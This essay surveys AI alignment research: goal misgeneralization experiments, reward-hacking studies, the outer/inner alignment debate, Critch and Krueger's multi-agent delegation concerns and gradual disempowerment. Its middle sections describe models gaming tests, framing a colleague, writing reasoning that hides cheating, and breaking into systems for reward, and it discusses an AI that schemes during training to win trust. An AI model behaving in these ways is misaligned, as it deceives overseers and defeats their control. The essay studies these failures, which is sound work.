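A system that scores badly has the wrong goal if the agent explanation makes its path more likely, and lacks skill if the device explanation does. The researchers tried this on a small grid where any open square could be the goal. A path that led neatly to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a system that had memorized one route and moved at random when it started somewhere else.

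This partly answers the complaint that nobody can separate goals from errors by watching behavior. An observer can separate the two if they first specify which goals are plausible and how an agent would pursue each one. On a grid, this requires one goal per square. Langosco and colleagues admitted that for large, complex systems, sensible values of P(R) are hard to choose and the computation quickly becomes impossible.

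### Language models that always pick A

Five years later, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, always putting the right answer at option A. Every reward was correct, since A was the right answer. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

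Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, which is close to guessing. It got about 67 percent right after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. Larger Qwen models mostly kept their accuracy despite the misleading pattern in their training data, so such a pattern doesn't always produce the wrong goal.

Language models write out their reasoning, which gives researchers evidence they lacked for the CoinRun agent. Many of the models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. In Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found this in 66 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent after ordinary training. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, found it in 19 percent. So the rate is uncertain, but by either measure the model often kept its skill at math and stopped using it to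 choose an answer, which is a fairly clear failure of objective robustness.

The habit also spread to a question with a harmful option and an honest one. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84 percent of the time when that option was listed as A and never when it was listed as B. An observer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had bad values. Mishra and colleagues tested only one such question, but swapping its options showed that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

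Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, separated having a skill from using it even more sharply. They trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labeled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it only for correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero.

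A simple formula explains why. If the model acts as character i in a share wᵢ of its answers, and that character earns an average reward rᵢ on the training questions, then

average reward = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

Training raises the average by increasing Alice's share, because Bob earns nothing on questions with label A. Training includes no questions with label B, so Alice's refusals on them never enter the formula.

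The researchers concluded that a lack of capability does not explain this failure well, which seems right, because the questions were identical. But the failure fits the CoinRun pattern only loosely, since the CoinRun agent competently went somewhere, whereas this model declined to answer. Calling "answer A, refuse B" its behavioral objective would let almost any behavior count as the competent pursuit of some objective. The researchers also put the two characters into the model deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that ordinary training produces it.

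Barzdukas and colleagues built another model that treated questions differently according to the year they mentioned. Training it on questions that mentioned 2025 did not fix its performance on questions that mentioned 2026, and further training on 2026 questions did not fix its performance on 2027 questions. A developer who retrained such a model regularly to correct it would always be a year behind.

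### When the reward itself is wrong

The reward was right in all of these experiments, but it was wrong in one that Anthropic published in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes models in that experiment that learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They learned it on Anthropic's own coding tasks and also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

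Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models because outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training system. They gave models hard programming problems and rewarded them when their code passed a set of tests. The setup had three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes to the models and asked them not to use any. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that mentioned the loopholes.

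In the version with the request, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. Training on the documents led only the two Olmo models to cheat. The effects beyond cheating were uneven. One run of the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials in a test for that behavior, but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5 percent of direct questions about alignment. Its combined misalignment score was 12.8 percent. The larger Olmo model scored about 6 percent, a clear increase over the same training with the loopholes closed. The increase was less certain for the smaller model because its comparison model had also become slightly worse.

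The cheating is an outer alignment failure, because the researchers wanted solved problems but rewarded passed tests. Framing a colleague is harder to classify, because nothing in the training rewarded it. It looks like a goal or habit that spread to new situations in a way nobody chose, which would make it a failure of objective robustness. Yet closing the loopholes would probably have prevented much of it, so if an institution had separate teams for the two branches, the outer team might fix the inner team's problem. Flawed rewards were not the only cause, though, since the invented documents raised the misalignment scores of two of the models before any rewards were involved.

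Golechha and colleagues also found that written reasoning can mislead researchers who rely on it alone to judge a model's motives. When they penalized models for drifting too far from their original behavior, some still cheated but wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly.

In August 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were exploitable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model became willing to do various harmful things for a high score, including breaking into other systems without authorization in simulated security tests. The starting version of the model never attempted such intrusions. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond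 the current task.

Hubinger is one of the authors, but his diagram does not settle where this model belongs. The model pursued high scores in new situations, as it had been trained to do, so one could say that it was robustly pursuing a bad base objective, which is a pure outer failure. Or it may have pursued high scores as a means to something else. OpenAI studies the same behavior under the name "reward-seeking", and its definition covers both a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses that approval to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. A model of the second kind would be deceptive, which Hubinger never counts as an outer failure. Behavior where a grader is present could look the same in both cases, so the classification depends on evidence about the model's internal workings.

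### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Instead of asking which goal a model has, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether its failures point toward any goal at all. They gave the same task to a model many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes. Suppose the right answer is 50. A model that always answers 60 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias. A model that answers 40 half the time and 60 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, but all of it is variance, because its average answer is correct. The paper defines a model's incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

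The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means their ability to identify the right goal improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently.

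Hägele and colleagues inferred that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, the capability robustness branch deserves more attention than many alignment researchers give it. They also split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. These parts roughly match inner and outer alignment, and variance roughly matches capability robustness, so their formula is much like a numerical version of Hubinger's diagram.

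The correspondence is loose, however. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias even though nothing is wrong with its goal. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish consistent errors caused by a wrong goal from those caused by ignorance.

The paper's forecast also depends on good rewards. The researchers believed their tasks' objectives had no serious flaws, but they worried that where an objective was flawed, the flaw would come to cause most of the errors of more capable models. In Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable environments, the model carried out long sequences of harmful actions in pursuit of its score, which fits that worry better than the picture of random accidents.

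A planning method for game-playing agents raises a different doubt about separating work on goals from work on capabilities. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction as a sensible way to describe behavior. But its main remedy, teaching an agent to recognize targets it can't reach, reduces both kinds of failure. Judging whether a target is reachable takes skill, and an agent that judges well is less likely to adopt a bad target. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes treating all of alignment as a generalization problem. One of its examples is a program that passes every test but contains a subtle bug. The model that wrote it may have exploited the tests or failed to generalize beyond them.

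### Turner's case that the split makes things harder

The experiments test whether people can tell the branches apart. Alex Turner objects that even if they can, aiming at both outer and inner alignment is a bad plan. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022) explains why, using the example of an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. In the usual approach, engineers write a grading procedure that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and then get the AI to care about high grades. But such an AI doesn't care about diamonds, so if it can find a plan that earns a high grade without producing any, it will prefer that plan.

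The better the engineers do at inner alignment, therefore, the harder the AI searches for mistakes in the grading, and the closer to perfect the grading has to be. Turner was 95 percent confident that any such procedure would have mistakes for a very intelligent AI to find. He thought it wiser to build an AI that cares about diamonds directly. He argued that reward can shape an AI's values without matching them, just as a chisel shapes a statue without looking like it. His main example is people, who acquired human values without anyone first writing down a flawless score and making them care only about that.

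Anthropic's reward-seeking model looked for ways to satisfy the grader almost regardless of the consequences, much as Turner said an AI that cares about grades would. But Turner had also argued that trained agents would probably not end up mainly pursuing their own reward, and this one apparently did, at least after training on many exploitable tasks. Engineers who follow his advice and treat reward as a tool for shaping the model still have to keep the model from coming to care about reward itself.

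The best defense of the split between outer and inner alignment is that it doesn't require perfection. Turner quotes Christiano as saying that the objective should capture what people want "well enough to be getting on with", though ideally it would do so exactly. Christiano also said that he mostly uses the terms for one particular two-step strategy, and Turner said that he did not object equally to everything called outer and inner alignment. Turner's argument is strong against a plan to find a flawless scoring rule and an AI devoted to it, but much weaker against an engineer who sees an agent run past a coin and wants to know whether to change the scoring or the training levels.

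### A complete list can still be a bad division

In 2021 Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, combined Hubinger's two diagrams into one and–or graph. He found that the diagrams define outer alignment differently, in addition to grouping the boxes differently. In the diagram focused on objectives, outer alignment means that the base objective agrees with what people want in general, while in the one focused on generalization, the objective only has to agree with what people want on the training distribution, and robustness has to cover everything outside it.

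A commenter objected to all such graphs, arguing that a complete set of necessary subgoals may not be a good way to divide a problem. In a good division, each subproblem would depend on only one or a few components of the system, such as the training objective, the data or the learning algorithm. Different teams could then work without constantly undoing each other's changes. Ideally, outer alignment would concern only the objective, and inner alignment would concern the network and the algorithm.

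CoinRun supports this objection. Changing the training levels, which belong to neither of those ideal boxes, corrected the agent's goal. The levels also determine which skills the agent learns, so the teams for objective robustness and capability robustness would both want to control them. Golechha and colleagues' experiment has a similar overlap, because a flaw in the reward affected behavior that the reward never measured.

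A reply to the commenter defended the subgoals as things to try one at a time, even if the solutions never fit together. It gave the example of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Its inventor listed several smaller properties that such a method should have, found ways to achieve them separately, then combined more and more of them until one method had them all. The finished method has no parts that correspond to the original subproblems. On this view, an agent that reliably goes for the coin is worth building even if the technique is useless for training a language model, because it may suggest another technique that is useful. This is a good reason for researchers to use the diagram, though not for a manager to organize departments by it.

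### A quiz that divided the experts

Shah went further in 2023 and argued that people should mostly stop classifying failures as outer or inner. He had quizzed more than ten full-time alignment researchers on two stories. In the first, an AI learns to write changes to a computer program, and people reward it for useful ones, judging every change correctly during training. After its release, the AI forces people to spend their days approving useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. The second story was the same, except that the AI was already planning this during training and wrote useful changes to win people's trust. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment.

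The two answers can't both be right, because the story with the secret plan only adds detail to the other one. If the detailed story is clearly an inner failure, the shorter one is at best ambiguous. Shah attributed part of the difficulty to ambiguity about the AI's objective. The failure is inner if the objective was to write useful changes, because the AI departed from it, but outer if the objective was to get people to click "approve", because the AI did that. The two objectives gave the same rewards during training.

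CoinRun escapes this problem, as Shah noted, because a computer program defines the reward in every possible level. But whether a failure counts as inner or outer can still depend on something that had no effect on the agent. Suppose one team rewards its agent for getting the coin and another for reaching the end of the level, and both train only on levels where the coin is at the end. The agents receive identical rewards and, given the same random numbers, become identical. When the coin is placed elsewhere, both run past it. By the usual definitions, the team that rewarded the coin has an inner failure and the other team has an outer one.

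Researchers have suggested other ways to decide whether a failure is outer or inner. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo proposed asking whether the failure came mainly from incorrect rewards in training or from the model's tendency to generalize in a certain way. Shah thought this was an improvement but pointed out that there is often no single main cause. Golechha and colleagues' models are an example. Another approach is to check whether any feedback that people actually gave in training was bad. In the quiz, none was, so both stories describe inner failures. But if good feedback must reward useful work only when the AI does it for good reasons, then rewarding the scheming AI was a mistake, and its story describes an outer failure.

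*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* argues that the confusion is fairly simple to clear up by deciding beforehand what the reward has to handle and what the training process does. Shah similarly thought the terms were more useful for structuring a plan than for labeling failures. The plan would be to decide what good feedback is, find a way to provide it, then look for new situations where the AI would still behave badly and fix those.

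The two CoinRun teams show why this is worth doing, because their identical agents need different repairs. The team that rewarded the coin can repair its agent by moving the coin in some of the training levels, without changing the reward. If the other team does the same, its agent will learn even more firmly to run past the coin, because doing so still earns points.

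## Critch and Krueger on many people and many AI systems

Outer alignment, inner alignment and the two kinds of robustness all concern one AI system and the operator it serves. Critch and Krueger objected in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that people could solve all of these problems and still be in danger, because there will be many powerful AI systems serving many people. They examined 29 technical research directions and asked how each might help humanity survive or make its extinction more likely. They focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, whereas people disagree about what it means for AI to benefit humanity.

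### Delegation

Critch and Krueger use the general term "delegation" for people handing responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. The term keeps attention on the people, who are still accountable for what they hand over. It also applies when the AI has no goals of its own, just as a person can delegate sums to a spreadsheet, whereas Christiano's definition of alignment requires an AI that tries to do something.

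There are four combinations, depending on how many people and how many AI systems take part. The people always come first in the name:

- *Single/single:* a patient asks one AI for advice about a diet.
- *Single/multi:* the owner of a warehouse runs a fleet of robots.
- *Multi/single:* the members of a town council share one AI that drafts the budget.
- *Multi/multi:* thousands of investors each use their own trading program on the same stock exchange.

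The "single" human can also be an institution that is organized well enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger left open when an institution meets that condition. If a company's directors disagree about what their AI is for, the AI may in practice have several operators, even though the company is formally one.

Most alignment research has studied single/single delegation, and Critch and Krueger understood why. If AI wiped out humanity, it would clearly not have done what people wanted, and getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard. But they expected any single/single situation to be short-lived, a prediction they called the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want some control over such a powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never really expected to succeed. The creators could also make money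 by selling copies, and rival groups would try to build their own version once they saw what the system could do.

Several developers can also create a danger that none of them would have created alone. In one example in ARCHES, Group A releases a powerful AI for managing machine-learning projects, but it lacks one key ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. Group A's system finds the algorithm, and humanity can no longer stop the resulting system. Neither group set out to build the dangerous system, so neither tried to make it safe. A map with one developer and one AI doesn't show who was responsible for noticing the danger.

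Whether anyone should work on this in advance depends on how well people would cope without such work, and Critch and Krueger gave evidence on both sides. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol against CFCs in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. A community of engineers with no formal hierarchy created and governs the internet's basic protocols. On the other hand, trading programs run simultaneously by competing investors caused the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. In the First World War, armies had machine guns and mustard gas before their leaders understood how such weapons would affect a battle.

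ARCHES also contains an earlier form of Krueger's thought experiment about people waking up much smarter. If in ten years half of all people could think 1,000 times faster, science and diplomacy might advance very quickly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might quickly increase too. Critch and Krueger didn't predict whether society would cope with many aligned AI systems, but they thought it wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world became unstable enough to need the answers.

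### Alignment, safety and existential safety

In November 2020 Critch published a post on the Alignment Forum that rated ten areas of research. He started with vocabulary, because he thought that several blogs, including the one he was writing on, were wrong to treat three terms as near-synonyms:

- *AI safety* means getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, including the risk that a self-driving car hits someone.
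- *AI existential safety* means preventing AI from posing risks that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse.
- *AI alignment* means getting an AI system to try, or to succeed, in doing what a person or institution wants.

He called the "try" version intent alignment and the "succeed" version impact alignment. (This is more demanding than Hubinger's impact alignment, which an AI can achieve by doing nothing.)

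Some of Critch's reasons for separating the terms were about whether they would keep their meanings. He argued that as more people work on AI safety, fewer will accept that "AI safety" secretly refers to extinction, and those who want to discuss extinction will resent sharing a name with car safety. His more important reason was that solutions to alignment could create new dangers, which people are less likely to notice if they use "alignment" to mean "preventing extinction". He said about half of his motivation for writing the post was concern that progress on single/single alignment would not be enough.

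He compared alignment researchers to earlier AI researchers, who saw making AI more capable as a stepping stone to safe and useful products. Many of those earlier researchers thought it was too soon to worry about alignment. He thought alignment researchers were now treating single/single work as a stepping stone in the same way, and assuming it was too soon to worry about society.

The post's ratings of how much each area helps existential safety are listed below. Critch described them as entirely subjective and said he had hardly deferred to other researchers at all.

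| Research area | What it studies | Simplest setting | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar situations | No people, one AI | 1 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | Single/single | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems to interact | No people, many AIs | 2 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and decisions | No people, one AI | 3 |
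| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding unintended consequences | Single/single | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | Single/single | 6 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | Multi/single | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | Multi/single | 7 |
| Interpretability | Making an AI's reasoning readable | Single/single | 8 |
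| Accountability | Holding AI systems and their makers to account | Multi/multi | 8 |

The two areas with the lowest score are central to the maps that Christiano and Hubinger drew. Preference learning is a large part of outer alignment, and both of Hubinger's kinds of robustness are about unfamiliar situations. Critch saw some value in studying these areas, and gave each 4 out of 10 for what a researcher could learn from it. But companies already want reliable AI, products that people like and advertisements that people click on, so he expected progress in them to bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties about it. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* repeats the warning from ARCHES that solving some single/single problems could speed up deployment.

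The scores don't simply rise with the number of people and AI systems involved. Interpretability, a single/single area, shares first place, mainly because Critch thought institutions that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, and it is easier to cooperate with an institution whose systems you can inspect. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves many AI systems but scores only 2, because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of machines, and machines that cooperate well with one another might leave people out.

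Critch most valued research that helps society govern AI. Lawmakers are reluctant to demand something that engineers call impossible. A company can easily claim that a demand is unreasonable if the technique for meeting it is ten years away, but this is harder once somebody has published the technique. So he wanted computer scientists to anticipate what the public would demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start showing how to meet those demands.

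A commenter who had worked for a maker of medical equipment doubted that technology was holding regulation back. Such companies already have to document every step of development, and a regulator who finds the process inadequate can keep the product off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI without waiting for progress in interpretability. This is a good objection to part of Critch's argument, since an audit needs only records. It is weaker when regulators need to know what a model is trying to do, because the records may not show this.

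### A million operations

Critch supported his concern for society as a whole with a calculation. He listed operations that will happen a great many times: a person delegates a task to an AI, a company puts an AI into a new setting, one AI builds or upgrades another, two AI systems interact. Suppose that a million such operations take place, any one of which could lead to a catastrophe. If p is the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that an operation is safe, given that all the earlier ones were, then

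P(all safe) = p^1,000,000

To be 55 percent sure that all of them are safe, we need

p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

or about 99.99994 percent. The result is very sensitive to small changes. At 99.9999 percent, the chance that everything goes well is about 37 percent, and at 99.999 percent it is about one in 22,000. Similar reasoning applies to harm that accumulates, such as pollution. To keep the total below 100 units, a million operations can cause at most 0.0001 units each on average. (Critch wrote 0.00001, which would limit the total to 10.)

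The calculation is correct, but the condition "given that all the earlier ones were" matters. Suppose copies of one model carry out all million operations, and an engineer is 55 percent sure that this model would never do anything catastrophic. The engineer is then 55 percent sure that all million operations are safe, without having been 99.99994 percent sure of any particular one beforehand. The operations all depend on whether the same model is safe, which is a single/single question. Critch's figure is more worrying when operations can fail for separate reasons, for instance when many companies' systems interact in untested combinations.

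Critch also asked how anyone could know that an operation that was safe the first 1,000 times would be safe a million times if the setting keeps changing. He acknowledged that this was a question for out-of-distribution robustness, which he had scored 1 out of 10.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano also noted in a comment on the post that robustness research is basically meant to check whether a system will keep a property that engineers can only test for during training. He wondered whether Critch considered this the easy part of the problem or thought the field was making no real progress on it.

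They also had different models of how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that a company releases its AI once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better research only brings the date forward. Christiano thought that a company weighs several qualities together. Suppose a system scores 60 for reliability and 20 for speed, and each score rises by 5 a year. A company that requires a reliability of 70 will release the system in two years. If a research advance adds 10 points of reliability, the company will release it now, still with a reliability of 70. A company that instead requires a combined score of 100 would also release the system in two years with a reliability of 70 without the advance, but with it the company will release the system in one year, with a reliability of 75.

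In Christiano's model, the research makes the released product more reliable and brings it out sooner. Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so much that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data, and the answer may vary between industries.

Christiano's main complaint was that Critch had left out the ordinary argument for alignment. Critch had mentioned two ways alignment might help existential safety. People could use it as a metaphor for aligning the global effects of AI, or they could build a powerful aligned AI to make the world safer, which Critch considered close to taking over the world. Christiano gave a more direct argument. AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. If developers can control what their systems are trying to do, this becomes less likely.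 He asked which part of this Critch rejected. Christiano also opposed plans to take over the world, but said aligned AI could help in other ways, such as drafting and negotiating agreements.

The disagreement about institutions was deeper. In his post, Critch had predicted an "alignment revolution" in which companies learn to make powerful AI that does what its user wants, come under strong pressure to sell it, and so spread it widely. He expected society to then become too complicated for people to follow and too fast for them to monitor. Algorithms would have to hold other algorithms accountable, and Critch didn't believe that current laws could keep such an economy stable. This is why he gave computational social choice a 7. He also thought that leaving these questions to future AI systems would be a terrible idea, because people who haven't studied the questions can't check the answers.

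Christiano replied that if people struggle to understand a more complicated society, one remedy is AI that represents their interests in understanding and changing it, which seems to be a single/single problem. He added that institutions will have AI too. He agreed that the legal system might fall behind, but would respond by improving the relevant institutions directly or by making AI better at the tasks that help guide society. He thought computer scientists were probably not the best people for either job, and was surprised that he and Critch had reached such different views from such similar starting points.

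Critch answered that giving everyone an aligned assistant was like "turning up the volume" on each person's power to act, which doesn't automatically make a society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, meaning that outsiders can see how the systems work and tell that they are beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he argued, people will fight over what the systems are doing, and competition will intensify. He doubted it was enough to build AI that doesn't fit and hope it will realize that its users would want it to change. He thought AI had to be built to fit from the start to bring existential risk below about 3 percent.

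The assistant who buys fruit shows what they disagree about. If only one person has an assistant who bargains well, that person gets cheaper apples. If everybody has one, each purchase may take longer and require more lawyers, even though every assistant does what its employer wants. Christiano could answer that the employers don't want this either, so good assistants would help them agree on a simpler way of trading. Whether they would succeed depends on why people fail to coordinate. Better assistants solve the problem if people lack good advice and negotiators, but they may only raise the stakes if people's interests really conflict.

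Critch never showed that Christiano's direct argument was wrong. His position is more plausible as a claim about where the remaining risk lies. He told Christiano that he put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, which some researchers call structural risk. Christiano had suspected from the beginning that most of their disagreement came from different estimates of this kind. Christiano later said he had never claimed that alignment was the most important thing to work on, though he thought it was one of the best ways to deal with misaligned AI. Computational social choice was not near the top of his own list.

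### Shah's four points

Shah defended working on single/single alignment in a note to Koch, who printed it on December 30, 2020. He was speaking for himself but thought that Christiano had similar views. He made four points:

1. Single/single alignment does not guarantee that AI goes well, and ARCHES highlights many other things that could go wrong.
2. It is an unusually clear technical problem that people can work on early. A researcher trains an AI in some environment and wants to be sure that it is not trying to hurt anyone, which doesn't depend on what governments will do or how the public will feel about AI.
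3. A solution would help in multi/multi situations. If people want AI to treat them fairly, it helps to have a method for building an AI that aims at the human idea of fairness.
4. Governments, courts, police and antitrust authorities seem better suited than technical researchers to the parts of multi/multi work that remain. Shah was much better at technical work, so that was what he should do, but he was glad that other people worked on the rest.

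Shah guessed that Critch would disagree most with the fourth point but was not sure why. The alignment revolution suggests one reason, which is that courts and police may be too slow for an economy that AI systems run. Shah was much more optimistic about this. He put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10 percent, assuming that nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. He also noted that he and Critch might agree about how strongly companies are motivated to build reliable AI. In that case they would differ mostly about whether ordinary governance is enough.

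The third point is also relevant to Critch's table. Shah argued in his comment on the post that most public demands will have the form "make your AI satisfy P", where P is a vague phrase such as "be fair". Engineers would have to work out which behavior satisfies P, reward that behavior, and make sure it continues in new situations. Shah knew the last two steps as the problems of specification and robustness, and they overlap heavily with the areas that Critch scored lowest. So if governments start making the demands Critch hoped for, companies may need this research to comply. Critch could reply that companies will do it without help from people who worry about extinction.

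### Koch's redrawn map

Koch had written about ARCHES in October 2020, in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), and had praised Critch for distinguishing delegation from alignment. In December Koch redrew Christiano's map to include that distinction and Hubinger's terms. Koch described the result as only marginally different from the original. In simplified form, it looks like this:

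- Make AI go well
  - Make AI competent
  - Clarify the basic concepts
  - Delegate successfully
    - One person and one AI system: intent alignment
      - Pay or reduce the alignment tax
      - Outer alignment
      - Objective robustness
        - Inner alignment
    - Several people, several AI systems, or both
  - Cope with the impacts of AI

The largest change is that alignment becomes a special case of delegation. Koch thought it unclear what it would mean for many AI systems to be aligned with many people. Successful delegation between groups is easier to define, because groups of people already delegate to other groups, for example when they set up organizations. People can also delegate badly even if every AI involved is aligned, because alignment is a property of an AI and delegation is something people do.

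Koch's map puts the multi/multi branch beside the alignment branch. Shah pointed out that the same problems belong under coping with impacts on Christiano's map. The placement affects who is expected to work on them. A computer scientist using Christiano's map could reasonably leave these problems to policymakers, but Koch's map puts them next to the scientist's own box. The boundary between the new branch and coping with impacts is hard to draw, since a war between two armies with aligned AI, for example, fits either one.

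The branch for clarifying concepts covers what MIRI calls "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without continually talking nonsense by accident. Koch put the work on mesa-optimization here, as well as ARCHES itself. The branch is included because it helps people work on the other branches, which, unlike this one, describe things that have to be true of the world for AI to go well. Including it makes the map more useful to a student, but also more like a sorted list.

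Lower on the map, Koch used Hubinger's terms, replacing Christiano's "inner alignment" with "objective robustness" and keeping inner alignment as one way to achieve it. This lets the map cover the CoinRun agent, which may not have been a mesa-optimizer.

Koch also observed that the contents of the tree depend heavily on the goal at the top. Most people who want to prevent extinction also want AI to go well, but they would need a different tree for each goal. Competence belongs on Christiano's map, but if the goal is to avoid existential risk, competence arguably does more harm than good, since weak AI can't threaten humanity. Similarly, a traveler whose only goal was to avoid a plane crash would not put a plane ticket on the tree. Koch credited this point to Critch and Krueger, and it partly explains why Critch's table differs from Christiano's map. Critch scored research by how much it helps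 humanity survive, so he gave little credit to research that only makes AI more useful.

### Gradual disempowerment

The objection became more detailed in 2025. Critch had by then written a follow-up post attributing most of the risk of human extinction from advanced AI to processes that continue regardless of which people or machines carry them out, such as competition between companies. Krueger then helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of how such a process might work. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in ability.

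They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labor has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Somebody who wants coffee can reliably buy it, even though no one designed the economy to serve customers, because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and the customer has earned some too.

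If AI does most of the work more cheaply, this second support disappears. Wages are no longer the main source of household income. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content than one that taxes their work. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. These changes also reinforce one another, since companies that gain from replacing people can use the profits to influence politics and public opinion.

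Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment resembles a scenario in ARCHES in which autonomous corporations in mining, manufacturing and other industries trade mainly with one another until they no longer need people. No single developer would have decided to create that economy, so nobody would have been responsible for making it safe.

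The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". It also concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is even more pessimistic. It treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if people learn to align AI with a given user and developer. It considers humanity unlikely to survive for long afterwards.

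Critics question whether this is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. On this view, the idea is a useful way to look at these two familiar risks. Versions that involve neither are less plausible than a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI. It does take seriously a version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power.

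A defender of the paper replied that the answer depends on what "alignment" means. The convincing versions of gradual disempowerment do not require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but they do if it is one that does what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Wei Dai and Christiano had the same trouble with the word "want" in 2018. With a demanding enough definition, alignment solves gradual disempowerment, but then alignment also includes much of politics.

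Other critics expect people to notice and resist. They argue that if AI systems give honest advice and people keep formal control of companies and governments, owners and voters can change course when things start to go badly. Defenders of the paper point to climate change, where a broad scientific consensus has not produced enough action. They also suspect that AI advisers will not be good enough to help ordinary people in politics until about the time AI can push those people aside. The climate comparison is fair but not decisive, because most voters have not yet lost their income to climate change, and people who have just lost their jobs may act faster.

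Another reply to the critics concerns what an aligned AI might offer its owner. It could honestly say that it can build a more powerful successor with a 90 percent chance of being aligned. An owner who is losing to competitors might accept. If seven generations of systems each take the same chance, the probability that the last one is aligned, with no failure along the way, is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

No AI in this story needs to deceive anyone at the start. The story is a version of the worst error on Christiano's list, in which an aligned assistant builds an unaligned AI, but here the owner knows the risk and takes it because of what other people are doing.

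*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in two of the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This matters because people lose their economic leverage only if AI can replace them in nearly every role. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all jobs, people would still earn wages from the other half and could still strike.

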